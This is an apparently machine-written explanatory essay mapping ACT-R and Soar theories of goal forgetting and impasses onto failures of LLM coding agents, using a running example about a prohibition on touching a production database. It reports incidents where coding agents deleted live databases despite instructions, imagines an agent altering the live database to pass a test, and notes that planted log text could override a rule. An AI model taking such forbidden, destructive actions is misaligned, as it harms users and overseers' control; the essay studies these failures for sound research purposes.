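# What classical cognitive architectures predict about how LLM agents with memory fail

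## Cognitive architectures and LLM agents that run in a loop

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. An LLM agent combines such a model with a second program, the scaffold, which calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model writes down, and returns the results as more text. These agents now write software and do office work in runs that can last hours. A cognitive architecture is a computational theory of the fixed memories and processes that produce thought and action. The best known, ACT-R and Soar, grew out of work in the 1970s and 1980s.

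Cognitive architectures and LLM agents that run in a loop both store a goal, retrieve knowledge relevant to it, choose one step, and repeat. ACT-R and Soar also include explicit accounts of how a goal stays active, how a memory becomes hard to retrieve, and what happens when no next step is available. These accounts might predict failures in LLM agents, such as forgetting part of their instructions, but the similarity could be mostly in vocabulary. Much depends on which parts of the older theories still apply to LLM agents.

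### One pass through the loop

A user might tell a coding agent, "Fix the failing tests, do not touch the production database." The production database is the live one, which holds customers' records. In this example, the tests fail because one table lacks a column, and the project's settings file lists addresses for both the live database and a test copy.

Language models are "stateless" (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*), meaning that they keep nothing from one call to the next. The scaffold therefore has to supply everything the model needs on every call. The text a model can read in one call is its context window, which has a maximum length in tokens (words or pieces of words). Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the company's coding agent, Codex, supplies general instructions, descriptions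 of the available tools, permissions, project notes and the current folder before the user's message. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that marks how much weight its content should have.

The scaffold then calls the model, which outputs either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that runs the tests. A message ends the job for the moment. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the context, and calls the model again. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a short example that takes four turns. First, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It then opens the source file and the test file. Next, it edits the source and reruns the tests, and all three pass. Finally, it tells the user that the tests pass, and the loop stops because that message contains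 no tool request.

Larger tasks run out of space in the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older text with a shorter version, most often a summary that the model writes. Codex does this once the token count passes a threshold. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, does it by default at 90 percent of the window. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes several methods, including summarizing the text, clearing old tool results, and cutting the oldest messages. Experiments are needed to determine what gets lost, but developers already expect some loss. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive, and advises users to put lasting rules in a notes file, which the scaffold inserts into every request.

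The last component is notes saved in files. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes two such files for the company's coding agent, one with instructions that the user maintains and one where the agent saves its own lessons. Up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's file load at the start of each session. Inspect can also warn the model that compaction is near, so that it can first save decisions and next steps to files. An agent's notes can therefore affect its work a week later without anyone having checked them.

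In the example, the user tells the agent to fix the failing tests and not to touch the production database. Every test run adds new text about the tests to the context, but obeying the prohibition adds nothing, and ordinary work seldom brings it up again.

### What Newell, Anderson and Laird were after

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, wanted a formalism for how people solve problems. He and Herbert Simon used production systems, which are collections of if-then rules that act when their conditions hold. Sumers and colleagues recount a simple example from Newell and Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*, a thermostat rule: if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace. Besides rules, a system needs a way to choose which of several matching rules goes first, store intermediate results, and retrieve old knowledge when it is useful. Newell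 also thought that psychology was accumulating a separate small theory for each experiment, and he argued for single architectures that would have to account for all of the experiments.

The psychologist John Anderson built ACT-R in that spirit, mainly to model human behaviour, including its delays and mistakes. John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom built Soar, whose main purpose became building general AI agents. This difference affects how well each theory should apply to LLM agents. Many of ACT-R's limits are there because people have them, so a prediction from ACT-R can fail simply because a language model is not a person. Soar has much of its machinery because an agent needs it to keep working, and any kind of agent ought to run into trouble without it. Before any testing, Soar's predictions are therefore somewhat more likely to hold for LLM agents.

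The field has since shrunk. Sumers and colleagues say this is because the architectures could only handle worlds that logical predicates can describe and needed many handwritten rules. Language models have neither problem, so combining the two looks attractive.

### The parts that ACT-R and Soar share

Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, defines a cognitive architecture as the task-independent memory systems, data representations, processes and interfaces of an intelligent agent. ACT-R and Soar have most of these in common. Working memory holds the current situation, the goals, and whatever else drives the next step. Procedural memory holds knowledge of how to act, in the form of production rules. Declarative memory holds facts and experiences. Perception and motor modules connect these memories to the world.

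At the start of a cycle, working memory holds the results of perception and earlier steps. The architecture compares the conditions of its rules with those contents, selects one action and applies it, which takes about 50 milliseconds in models of people. The action changes working memory or sends a request to another module, for instance to move a hand or retrieve a fact. A retrieval from declarative memory starts from a cue, a partial description of the wanted item, and only one retrieval can run at a time. Then the cycle starts again. Neither architecture has a planning module, so complex behaviour has to come from long chains of these small steps. A fact in declarative memory has no effect on any step until a retrieval copies it into working memory.

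In Laird's judgment, ACT-R and Soar differ most in how they organise working memory. ACT-R has a fixed set of buffers, typically one for the goal, one for intermediate results, one for retrieved memories and a few for perception and movement. Each buffer holds a single chunk, which in ACT-R means a small set of labelled slots with values. (In Soar, "chunking" means a way of learning new rules.) New content overwrites the old, so an ACT-R model has to keep moving intermediate results to declarative memory and fetching them back. Soar's working memory is a graph of linked items with no built-in size limit. Soar can delete items whose activation, a running score of how recently and how often they were used, has fallen too low, but its users rarely switch this on.

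An ACT-R modeller would have to decide where to store the database rule. If it is a slot in the goal chunk, production rules can match it for as long as that chunk stays in the buffer. If it is a separate chunk in declarative memory, it has no effect until a cue retrieves it, and the cue may retrieve a more active chunk instead. In Soar, the database rule could stay in working memory for the whole job, but it would only matter if a production rule tested for it before the agent issued a database command.

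### The correspondence with LLM agents

Sumers and colleagues proposed the mapping between cognitive architectures and language agents that most later work builds on. A production is a rule that rewrites one string as another, and a language model does something similar. Given a prompt X, it assigns a probability P(Y|X) to each possible continuation Y, and one call turns X into X followed by a sampled Y. On this view, a model is a huge probabilistic production system whose rules nobody wrote and nobody can read. The control methods that older architectures used to manage their productions should therefore suit a language model as well.

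| Part | In ACT-R and Soar | In an LLM agent, after Sumers and colleagues | In the database example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Current situation, goals, intermediate results | Data kept between calls, from which the scaffold builds each prompt | The user's instruction, the latest test output |
| Episodic memory | Past experience (a separate store only in Soar) | Records of earlier steps and sessions | The log of last week's repair |
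| Semantic memory | Facts | Written facts and conclusions | A note giving the address of the test copy |
| Procedural memory | Production rules | The model's weights and the agent's code | Debugging habits from training; the code that runs commands |
| Decision cycle | Match, select, apply, repeat | Propose, evaluate, select, execute, repeat | Run the tests, edit, run them again |

Many agents do less than the last row suggests. When Sumers and colleagues surveyed the field, most systems generated one action and executed it, without a step for weighing alternatives.

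The first row also needs some care. Sumers and colleagues define working memory as whatever the scaffold keeps from call to call, and the prompt draws on a subset of it. This is stricter than the common practice of equating working memory with the context window, as *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) does in its mapping. The difference can hide a failure. For example, Inspect retains the full message history even after compaction has shortened what the model reads, so a search of the log would find the database rule even though the model was working without it. Predictions about behaviour should therefore be based on the text that went into the call.

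### Where the correspondence breaks

An LLM's context window holds far more than working memory does in ACT-R or in people. A buffer in ACT-R holds one chunk, and experiments on people tend to put the limit of working memory at a handful of items. The sample session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window* has room for 200,000 tokens, about the length of a fair-sized book. A prediction that an agent will drop its goal because four or five newer items pushed it out should therefore fail. Context length still matters, though. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites reported accuracy losses of 14 to 85 percent as contexts grow, even with all the relevant information still present, so text can be in the window and still have little effect. If ACT-R has something to offer about long contexts, it is probably its account of competition between memories rather than its buffer sizes.

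In ACT-R, an unused memory loses activation as time passes. Text in a context window doesn't. A sentence is the same string after three turns or three hundred, and in Codex each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next until something triggers compaction. Leaving the agent idle overnight changes nothing. However, more text accumulates after the sentence as the agent runs, and compaction may then remove the sentence in one step. Applying a forgetting curve to agents therefore requires replacing time with another variable, most naturally the amount of intervening text. The theory doesn't dictate which variable to use, so there is more freedom to adjust its predictions to fit the results.

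The mismatch with the most serious consequences is in control. ACT-R and Soar keep the contents of thought apart from the machinery that processes them, and commands to a module come from a fixed set of symbols. Laird describes a "wall" between an agent's data and the metadata, such as activation, that govern retrieval and choice, so the agent's rules can neither inspect nor directly alter the metadata. In an LLM agent, the user's prohibition, a comment in a source file and the output of a command all arrive as text in one stream. If a log file contains the words "safe to modify the database", the model receives them in the same stream as the rule against modifying it. Role labels help, but whether the model gives them priority depends on what it learned in training. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of stored notes in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with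 lasting memory. They argue that LLM agents have adopted the names of the older memory types without the enforcement, so nothing stops a lesson about procedure from overwriting a fact, or an expired permission from licensing a new action.

Scaffolds can restore some of this separation in ordinary code. For example, Anthropic's scaffold lets the user block a tool, and no text in the context can then unblock it. Such code cannot easily reproduce Soar's impasse, the state the architecture enters when its knowledge does not settle what to do next, because a language model returns some continuation for any input.

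Fan and Lan (2026) review ten older architectures and dozens of modern systems in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*. They accept a mapping between an older architecture and a modern system only if the parts match, the connections between the parts match, and at least one property of the original survives. A searchable notes file and ACT-R's declarative memory both supply past information, but calling both "memory" establishes very little because they differ in decay, competition between memories, and retrieval time.

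### Goal loss, goal drift and memory corruption

Three kinds of failure need separate names, because they have different causes and call for different repairs.

- **Goal loss:** the goal or rule is no longer in anything the model reads. After compaction the summary runs "user wants the failing tests fixed, two of three now pass", and the database has dropped out.
- **Goal drift:** the goal is still in what the model reads, but behaviour departs from it. The prohibition stands at the top of the context, and on turn 90 the agent adds the missing column to the live database to get the last test through.
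- **Memory corruption:** a stored note or summary is false, or has lost the conditions under which it was true, and the agent uses it again. The user once approved a change to the test copy, the agent's notes say "database changes approved", and next week's session acts on that.

Chen and colleagues found a real case of corruption in a coding agent's records. The task was to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The summary changed this to removing the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the code broke.

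Nobody can tell from the damage alone which failure caused it. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Fortune (2025) reported that the loss covered data on more than 1,200 executives. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of a small software company, PocketOS, with a single call to its cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Both agents later confessed, but a confession is weak evidence about the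 cause because it comes from a new call, with a new context in which somebody has just pointed out the rule. The input to the call that issued the deletion is much better evidence. The failure was drift if that input contained the rule, loss if the rule was missing, and corruption if a false permission had replaced it.

### What counts as a prediction passing or failing

A useful prediction from a cognitive architecture should specify a cause that the architecture singles out and which failures should become more or less common when that cause changes. It should also differ from the simpler explanation that longer inputs make models worse. For example, "agents forget things on long jobs" is not worth testing as a prediction of ACT-R, because everyone already expects it.

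Interference, for example, is the failure to retrieve the right item because similar items compete with it. ACT-R implies that similar material should interfere more than unrelated material. To test this, researchers could give two agents the database rule, followed by the same amount of further text. One agent would get text full of similar rules about other databases, and the other would get text about page layout. The prediction passes if the first agent breaks the original rule clearly more often, over enough runs to rule out chance. It fails if both agents break the rule equally often or the second breaks it more often. If a version of the theory could explain either result after the fact, neither result would support it.

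Some predictions can't be tested on an LLM agent because the agent lacks the part they depend on. ACT-R's prediction that memories decay during idle time is an example. If an agent's memories don't decay this way, that is a limit of the analogy and shouldn't count as a refutation of ACT-R, which is a theory about people.

Repairing an agent is another way to test an architecture. If the architecture has correctly identified what is missing, adding it should reduce the particular failure it was meant to prevent. Fan and Lan want each old mechanism stated as a hypothesis that an experiment could reject, and compared with the closest existing system instead of with a bare agent. For the database rule, the obvious alternative is simply to repeat the rule in every prompt. A goal buffer borrowed from ACT-R has to work better than that before its success counts as evidence for the theory behind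 it.

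## Theory: how ACT-R predicts goals are forgotten

In the late 1990s, ACT-R could forget a fact but not a pending goal. It kept goals on a goal stack, a last-in, first-out list of the kind programmers use. A new subgoal goes on top and directs behaviour. Finishing it removes it from the list, and the goal underneath takes over. For the coding agent with the failing tests, the stack might hold "fix the tests" at the bottom, "add the missing column" above it, and "find the address of the test copy" on top. Each goal comes back the moment the one above it is done, however long it has waited. (Soar has a goal stack too.)

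A goal stack that stores goals perfectly can't explain why an agent would forget its goal. The part of ACT-R that might explain it began as an argument for removing the stack.

### Why the goal stack had to go

*Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) describes the goal stack as originally a convenience. Early researchers wanted to know how people break a problem into parts, and it was simpler to assume that the larger goal would still be there when a person came back to it. John Anderson and Christian Lebiere, who described the 1998 version of ACT-R, admitted they were not "particularly sanguine" about perfect goal memory. Other psychologists treated this assumption as a finding. Marsh, Hicks and Bink, for example, ruled out rehearsal as the reason people remember intended actions so well, partly because goals in an earlier version of the theory needed no rehearsal.

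If people had such a stack, they would remember pending goals perfectly, in the right order and without using any mental capacity. *Memory for Goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 1999) cites evidence against all three predictions. People remember actions they are going to carry out better than actions they will only check as someone else does them, although a stack would hold both equally well. They work through the goals of an arithmetic problem in orders that vary from person to person and even within one person. On reasoning puzzles, people whose strategies leave fewer goals to hold in memory do better, so holding goals seems to use mental capacity.

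Altmann and Trafton instead switched the stack off and stored each goal as an ordinary chunk in declarative memory. A goal then fades and competes with other chunks as any fact does, and the most active goal at a given moment directs behaviour.

### The activation equations

Activation in ACT-R is a number that estimates how likely a chunk is to be useful now. One part of it, the base level, depends only on the chunk's history:

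B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

Here n is the number of times the person has stored or retrieved the chunk, t₁ to tₙ are the times since each of those uses, d is the rate of decay, and ln is the natural logarithm. Modellers nearly always set d to 0.5. Each use adds a term to the sum, and each term shrinks over time, quickly at first and then slowly. If the chunk has been used only once, B drops by about 0.7 each time the delay quadruples, whether from 1 second to 4 seconds or from 1 hour to 4 hours.

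The other parts are the present situation and chance. Trafton and Harrison (2023), in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*, give the full sum in a recent version of the theory:

A = B + W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + ε

A is the total activation. Each W is the share of attention on one cue, which is something the person is currently looking at or thinking about. The shares are normally equal and add up to 1. Each S is the strength of the link from that cue to the chunk. ACT-R sets S to a constant, often about 2, minus the natural logarithm of the cue's "fan", the number of chunks it is linked to. With a constant of 2, the link strength is 2.0 for a cue linked to one chunk and 0.9 for a cue linked to three. It is close to 0 for a cue linked to seven or eight, which makes that cue nearly useless. The term ε is random noise that changes from cycle to cycle.

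Because of the noise, retrieval is a matter of probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

In this formula, A is a chunk's activation before noise, τ (tau) is the threshold its activation must reach after noise is added for ACT-R to retrieve it, and s is the size of the noise, typically 0.3 or 0.4. When A equals τ, ACT-R retrieves the chunk half the time. With s at 0.4, it retrieves a chunk one unit above the threshold about 92 percent of the time and a chunk one unit below it about 8 percent of the time.

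A goal must be more active than every other goal, as well as above the fixed threshold, because ACT-R retrieves only the most active one.

### Interference, strengthening and priming

Altmann and Trafton derive three constraints from these equations. The first is the interference level, which they define as the expected activation of the most active goal other than the right one. Old goals are never deleted, so they remain as clutter. If the right goal's activation is above the interference level, that goal will probably direct behaviour, though noise can briefly make an old goal more active.

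Older goals still in memory interfere with a new goal, so the new goal needs strengthening. In the model, a person strengthens it by retrieving it repeatedly, about ten times a second, until it is clearly more active than the older ones. This takes time, so setting a goal should cause a measurable pause.

Strengthening every goal more can make the current one harder to retrieve, because old goals interfere with new ones. Suppose a new goal arrives every 7 seconds, which is Altmann and Trafton's estimate for the puzzle described below, and each is strengthened by n quick retrievals. Because time passes during the strengthening, the new goal's peak activation rises with only half the logarithm of n. The old goals each had n retrievals as well, and the interference level rises with the full logarithm, so more strengthening narrows the gap between the two. With s at 0.3, their formula puts the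 gap at about 1.2 after half a second of strengthening per goal, 0.65 after a second and a half, and 0.3 after three seconds. Half a second is still too little, because the goal falls below the retrieval threshold several seconds before the next one arrives. One to two seconds is roughly the best compromise.

The third constraint, priming, applies to a goal that a person has set aside. Newer goals are now more active, and only a cue linked to the old goal can make it the most active again. ACT-R forms such links when the cue and the goal are in attention together, so the cue has to be present both before the goal is suspended and when it is time to resume. For example, someone who hears the phone ring while editing a report might glance at the half-finished paragraph before answering. The paragraph will help them resume after the call because they looked at it with the goal in mind and it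 is still on the screen.

Good cues are also distinctive. Trafton and Harrison model an experiment by Einstein and McDaniel (1990), in which 24 younger and 24 older adults memorised lists of words and had to press a key whenever one particular word appeared. The younger adults remembered to press the key 83 percent of the time when the word was unfamiliar, such as "sone", but only 28 percent of the time when it was familiar, such as "rake". The older adults scored 94 and 36 percent. Familiar words have links to many other memories, which the fan term penalises. The exact percentages are uncertain because the word appeared only three times per person and the original report gave no measure of variability, but the difference is very large.

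Software agents run into the same problem. In *Preemptive Strategies for Overcoming the Forgetting of Goals*, Li and Laird (2013) point out that an agent has to retrieve a forgotten goal deliberately, but has no reason to try unless it already knows that the goal applies. They had a simulated delivery robot rehearse or retrieve all its pending goals at fixed intervals or whenever it entered a room. This works only for a limited number of goals, because the first can fade again while the robot is still going through the rest. Based on their fitted curve, the limit is roughly 1,500 deliveries when d is 0.5 and fewer than 40 when d is 0.9.

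### A worked example

The base-level equation can easily be applied to an agent's history by measuring time in loop steps instead of seconds. Suppose the agent read its main goal once, 100 steps ago, and has worked on a subgoal in each of the last 20 steps. In a second version of this example, the scaffold restates the main goal every 10 steps, most recently 10 steps ago.

| Item | Steps since each use | Sum of t^(−0.5) | B |
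|---|---|---|---|
| Main goal, read once | 100 | 0.10 | −2.3 |
| Subgoal, used at every step | 1, 2, 3, … 20 | 7.60 | 2.0 |
| Main goal, restated every 10 steps | 10, 20, 30, … 100 | 1.59 | 0.5 |

Restating the main goal raises its activation by 2.8, but that still leaves it about 1.6 below the subgoal. Even one step after a restatement, it only reaches about 0.9. If the agent's attention is on a single cue that points only to the main goal, the cue adds 2.0, which brings the restated goal to 2.5, above the subgoal. A cue that also points to two other things adds only 0.9, which isn't enough. Without the restatements, even the perfect cue leaves the main goal at −0.3, far below the subgoal. In ACT-R, then, repetition and a distinctive cue can together raise the main goal above the subgoal when neither would alone.

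This example illustrates the theory and does not model a transformer, the type of neural network inside current LLMs. No part of a transformer computes B, and the value of 0.5 comes from data on people. Counting in steps is also a choice. Any other constant unit would shift all three values by the same amount, which would preserve the differences between them but change the chance of clearing a fixed threshold.

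### Evidence from the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a tower of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first clear the disks above it. Moving the largest of those requires clearing the disks above that one, and so on. A four-disk puzzle takes at least 15 moves and a five-disk puzzle at least 31. The player has to remember a series of suspended goals or work them out again.

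Altmann and Trafton used data that Anderson and colleagues had collected in 1993. On four-disk puzzles solved without a wasted move, people paused for 9.7 seconds before move 1, 6.6 before move 9 and 5.4 before move 13, but only a little over 2 seconds before most other moves. The long pauses come when the player needs a new plan, and they get shorter because each plan involves one disk fewer than the last. In the model, this time goes to strengthening goals, at one to two seconds per goal. The model accounted for 99 percent of the variation in pauses on four-disk puzzles and 95 percent on five-disk puzzles. When Altmann and Trafton disabled the retrieval of old goals, the figure for five-disk puzzles fell to 52 percent.

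But a model with a perfect goal stack fits the pauses equally well, so the pauses don't show whether people have one. Errors are more informative. After fitting their model to the pauses, Altmann and Trafton used it, with the same settings, to predict how many moves people would need. It predicted averages of 17.7 and 50.6 moves for the two puzzle sizes, and people took 19.2 and 53.5. The stack model makes no errors, so it would have predicted 15 and 31. Altmann and Trafton stress that their predictions are within 10 percent, but that makes the fit look slightly better than it is, because most of the moves in both totals are unavoidable. Their model made 2.7 wasted moves on the small puzzle, where people made 4.2, and 19.6 on the large one, where people made 22.5. Still, it correctly predicted that errors would rise steeply with the number of goals to remember. Its account of cues has less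 support, because Altmann and Trafton had no direct evidence that people use the disks as reminders, as the model does.

Anderson himself gave up the stack soon afterwards. Anderson and Douglass (2001) gave people 15-move puzzles and found that they were slower when a move depended on an old goal. The older the goal, the slower they were and the more likely they were to have forgotten it. Their model explains this by decay alone. Each subgoal has a pointer to its parent, so a goal can fade but a wrong one can never take its place. This explanation is a serious rival to Altmann and Trafton's. If people forget goals only through decay, very little of the theory of goal forgetting carries over to LLM agents, because text in a context window doesn't decay.

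### What interruptions do

Experimenters can use interruptions to distinguish between the two explanations, because they can vary how long an interruption lasts and what happens during it. *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) reports four experiments with a simpler relative of the Tower of Hanoi, in which the disks are all the same size and the player copies a target arrangement. Hodgetts and Jones interrupted students partway through a planned series of moves and timed the next move.

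The first experiment varied the length of the interruption, during which twenty students rated their mood on one checklist for 6 seconds or on three for 18 seconds. The next move took 2.65 seconds without an interruption, about 4.9 after a short one and about 6.1 after a long one. Both theories predict this pattern. Students who knew that a long interruption was coming spent no extra time preparing for it. This counts against the idea in Altmann and Trafton's 1999 paper that people strengthen a goal according to how long they will have to hold it.

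The last experiment is harder to explain by decay alone. Every interruption lasted 9 seconds, during which 27 students looked at a blank screen, did four easy sums, or did one hard sum.

| During the 9 seconds | Time to make the next move |
|---|---|
| No interruption | 1.99 s |
| Blank screen | 2.84 s |
| Four easy sums | 5.17 s |
| One hard sum | 6.80 s |

The delay alone slowed the students by less than a second, and the hard sum slowed them by almost five. In a separate experiment, sums done between puzzles, when the students had no goal to hold, did not reliably slow them down, so the effort of changing tasks doesn't fully explain the slowdown. The number of competing goals doesn't fully explain it either, because one hard sum slowed the students more than four easy sums, which involve more separate tasks. Hodgetts and Jones suggest that a demanding task takes up attention that would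 otherwise help keep the suspended goal active. The students took longer to find their place after an interruption, but none of the interruptions reliably affected their accuracy.

That changes when nothing on the screen shows where a person was. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 students cycle through seven different judgments about a letter and a digit, in the order given by the word UNRAVEL. For example, U meant judging whether a character was underlined or italic, and N meant judging whether the letter was near the start of the alphabet. Every few steps, the students had to type a few characters and then pick up where they had left off. After interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds, they went to the wrong step 5.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent when they had not just been interrupted. With interruptions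 averaging 2.8 seconds, the error rates were 4.3 and 2.0 percent.

An ordinary step in this task also takes about 2.8 seconds, and students usually get through one without losing their place, so decay alone can't be the cause. Altmann and colleagues think that paying attention to the current step primes the next one, and that looking away stops this priming. After an interruption, students lost their place, but their answers within a step were no worse.

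The interference account predicts that an interruption causes more errors when its material is similar to the main task's, but the experiment with longer interruptions didn't show this. Half the students typed letters that were also answer keys in the main task, and the other half typed digits, yet the letters didn't cause more errors. The experimenters had varied the characters for a different reason, and typing four letters may be too slight a task to produce much interference. Still, the human evidence that an intervening task matters is clearer than the evidence that its similarity to the main task matters.

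### Steps skipped after the main goal

People sometimes forget the last step of a task when they have already met its main goal. They take the copies and leave the original in the photocopier, or take the cash and leave the card in the machine. Byrne and Bovair (1997) studied these slips, called postcompletion errors, in a laboratory procedure whose main goal is met just before the last step. People usually remember that step, but they miss it more often than chance would explain. A goal stack cannot produce this error. The goal of making copies goes on the stack first and comes off last, so every step should be done before it comes off.

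*Memory Processes of Sequential Action Selection* (Tamborello, Trafton and Altmann, 2015) describes Byrne and Bovair's model, in which activation flows from the main goal to the steps that serve it. The main goal is already satisfied when the last step is due. If the person is also busy with a demanding memory task, the last step's activation can fall below the threshold. Altmann and Trafton accept the link from the main goal to the last step but object to the model's fixed total amount of activation. With a fixed total, a finished goal fades only if other memories absorb its activation, so people would make more errors when they have less on their minds. In Altmann and Trafton's account, the finished goal fades with time instead. People forget the last step by default, and they avoid this because practice has made the step before it a cue.

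Tamborello and colleagues built a single ACT-R model for postcompletion errors and for the skipped and repeated steps in the UNRAVEL task. The model matched students' error rates in a version of the task with longer interruptions, of 13 to 32 seconds, explaining 87 percent of the variation. They conclude that a postcompletion error is an ordinary omission of a step that is weakly connected to the rest of the task. If that is right, a weakly connected step in the middle of a task would be just as easy to miss as one at the end.

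### Four predictions for LLM agents

Competing goals should make an agent more likely to forget its instructions than distance from them does. An agent that reads a hundred steps of routine log output after its instructions should follow them better than one that reads a hundred steps full of other tasks. This prediction assumes that goals compete to influence what a language model does, so that a second goal weakens the influence of the first. That is plausible, since each attention operation in a transformer divides a fixed total of weight among the pieces of text it can draw on. But a transformer runs many of these operations in parallel, and it may be able to follow two instructions without following either one less well. If competition matters, it is worth testing whether the number of rival goals, their similarity or their difficulty is responsible, because the experiments on people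 point to difficulty.

The longer an agent pursues a subgoal, the harder it should be to return to the main goal. The equations also predict that one long detour will do more damage than four short ones of the same total length, even though the short ones leave more old goals behind. After 40 steps on one subgoal, that subgoal has a base level of about 2.4. If the agent instead spends 10 steps on each of four subgoals, the latest one has a base level of only about 1.6 and the others have lower ones. Experiments that switch an agent's goal midway and then switch it back could test this. The prediction assumes that use strengthens a goal. A language model's weights stay fixed during a run, so the effect would have to come from the text in its context. The more of the recent context is about the subgoal, the more likely the model is to continue with it.

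To resume a suspended goal, an agent should need a cue that is still available. Suppose the user says not to touch the production database, whose address contains the word "prod". Seeing "prod" in a command 90 steps later should help the agent obey. If the settings file refers to the database only by a number, the agent should break the rule more often, even with the rule's full text still in the context window. This assumes that a model acts on an instruction mainly when something in the recent text points to it. The assumption is safest for goals in a notes file that the agent has to search, because something has to prompt the search terms. It is more doubtful for goals in the context window, which the model can read at every call. People also have to link the cue to the goal before they set the goal aside. That requirement may not apply to a language model, which already has links between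 related words from its training, so a cue that first appears when the agent resumes the goal might work just as well.

Finally, ACT-R predicts that agents will tend to skip clean-up and reporting steps once they meet the main goal. A coding agent might get the tests to pass and then leave its temporary files in place, or forget to tell the user that it changed a setting. This prediction assumes that in agents, as in ACT-R, these steps depend on the main goal for their influence and lose it when that goal is complete. A message that only announces success also ends the agent's loop, which makes skipping these steps more likely. The omissions could also occur because the last steps of a job come when the context is longest, or because training rewarded passing tests more than tidying up. A fair test would give the agent the same chore either just before or just after it meets the main goal,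 with about the same amount of text in the context. ACT-R predicts more omissions in the second case. If the agent skips the chore equally often in both, the length of the context or the chore's weak connection to the rest of the job is a better explanation.

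## Theory: how Soar predicts agents get stuck and mislearn

Soar's account of failure starts with an agent that still has its goal but doesn't know what to do next, whereas ACT-R's is about goals that an agent can no longer retrieve. In the running example, the agent gets stuck in Soar's sense if the test copy of the database needs a password that the agent doesn't have. The user's instructions are clear and still in the context window, but the agent can't run the tests.

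Soar follows a fixed procedure when it gets stuck. It records what kind of knowledge is missing, opens a separate workspace for finding it, and can turn the solution into a permanent rule. The theory is therefore relevant to agents that don't notice they are stuck and to agents that learn the wrong lesson from getting unstuck.

### How Soar chooses its next step

In Soar, each action an agent can take, such as adding two numbers or sending a command to a database, is an operator. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explains that Soar splits the knowledge about each operator among separate rules that propose, evaluate and apply it. In many older rule-based systems, one rule did all of this. Because of this split, a Soar agent can know that an action is possible without knowing whether it is a good idea, or choose an action without knowing how to carry it out.

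In each decision cycle, all rules that match working memory fire in parallel. They interpret new input and propose and compare operators until there are no new matches. A fixed decision procedure then picks one operator, the application rules carry it out, and Soar sends any resulting commands to the outside world.

The comparisons take the form of preferences. A rule can mark an operator as acceptable, as better or worse than another, or as the best or worst available. It can also reject an operator, require it or prohibit it. Soar cannot select a prohibited operator, however many other rules favour it. Soar may pick at random only among operators that its rules have marked as indifferent, meaning that any of them will do. An LLM, by contrast, usually samples its next word whether or not anything has established that the options are equally good.

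For the coding agent, one rule might propose running the tests on the test copy, another running them on the production database, and a third reading the test file again. The user's instruction becomes a prohibition on using the production database. Another rule ranks running the tests above reading the file, so Soar selects the operator that runs them on the test copy, but then has trouble when it tries to apply it.

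### What counts as being stuck

An impasse arises when the decision procedure can't select a new operator. The Soar manual defines the types below. Laird's introduction groups most of them into failures to propose, choose or apply an operator.

| Impasse | Cause | In the database example | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | Preferences don't separate two or more acceptable operators | Add the missing column by hand, or rerun the setup script | A preference for one, a rejection of the others, or a rule that makes them indifferent |
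| Conflict | Preferences contradict each other | One rule ranks searching for the password above asking the user, and another ranks asking above searching | A requirement for one, or a rejection of the alternatives |
| Constraint failure | Rules require two different operators, or require and prohibit the same one | A release checklist requires a run on the production database, which the user has prohibited | Withdrawing one of the clashing demands |
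| State no-change | No acceptable operator is available | The agent knows no way to get a password | A new proposal |
| Operator no-change | Soar has selected an operator, but nothing completes it | "Run the tests" stays selected because the command needs a password | Knowledge of how to apply it, or a change that makes another operator preferable |

Constraint failure is the only type of impasse that additional preferences can't resolve. The agent has two demands that it can't satisfy together, so one has to be dropped.

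An impasse isn't necessarily a fault. If the tests take ten minutes, "run the tests" will stay selected that whole time, and the agent should wait. Programmers also use operator no-change impasses on purpose, to break down large operators. A household robot may select "clean the room" without any rule that cleans a room in one step. The resulting impasse lets it work out the smaller steps.

A Soar agent can also get stuck without reaching an impasse. Impasses arise from missing or contradictory knowledge, and an agent can repeat a futile action when its knowledge is neither. Suppose its rules treat each "access denied" message as the end of a test run and then propose another run. Soar will select the new run without an impasse, and can keep doing so until some rule counts the failures. A Soar agent with badly written rules can therefore loop as an LLM agent can.

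### Finding the password in a substate

When an impasse arises, Soar creates a substate, a new part of working memory for resolving it. According to a Soar tutorial, the substate for a tie contains the type of impasse and an entry for each tied operator. The agent then has to evaluate the candidates, for example by imagining the result of each. After an operator no-change, it has to carry out the selected operator.

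The missing password would lead to the following steps:

1. Soar selects "run the tests on the test copy". No rule can complete the command without a password, so Soar declares an operator no-change impasse.
2. Soar creates a substate and links it to the original state, its parent. Through this link, rules working in the substate can read the parent's goal, its test results and the prohibition.
3. Rules that respond to this type of impasse propose searching the project's notes, searching memory and asking the user. If the agent can't choose between these, Soar creates another substate below the first.
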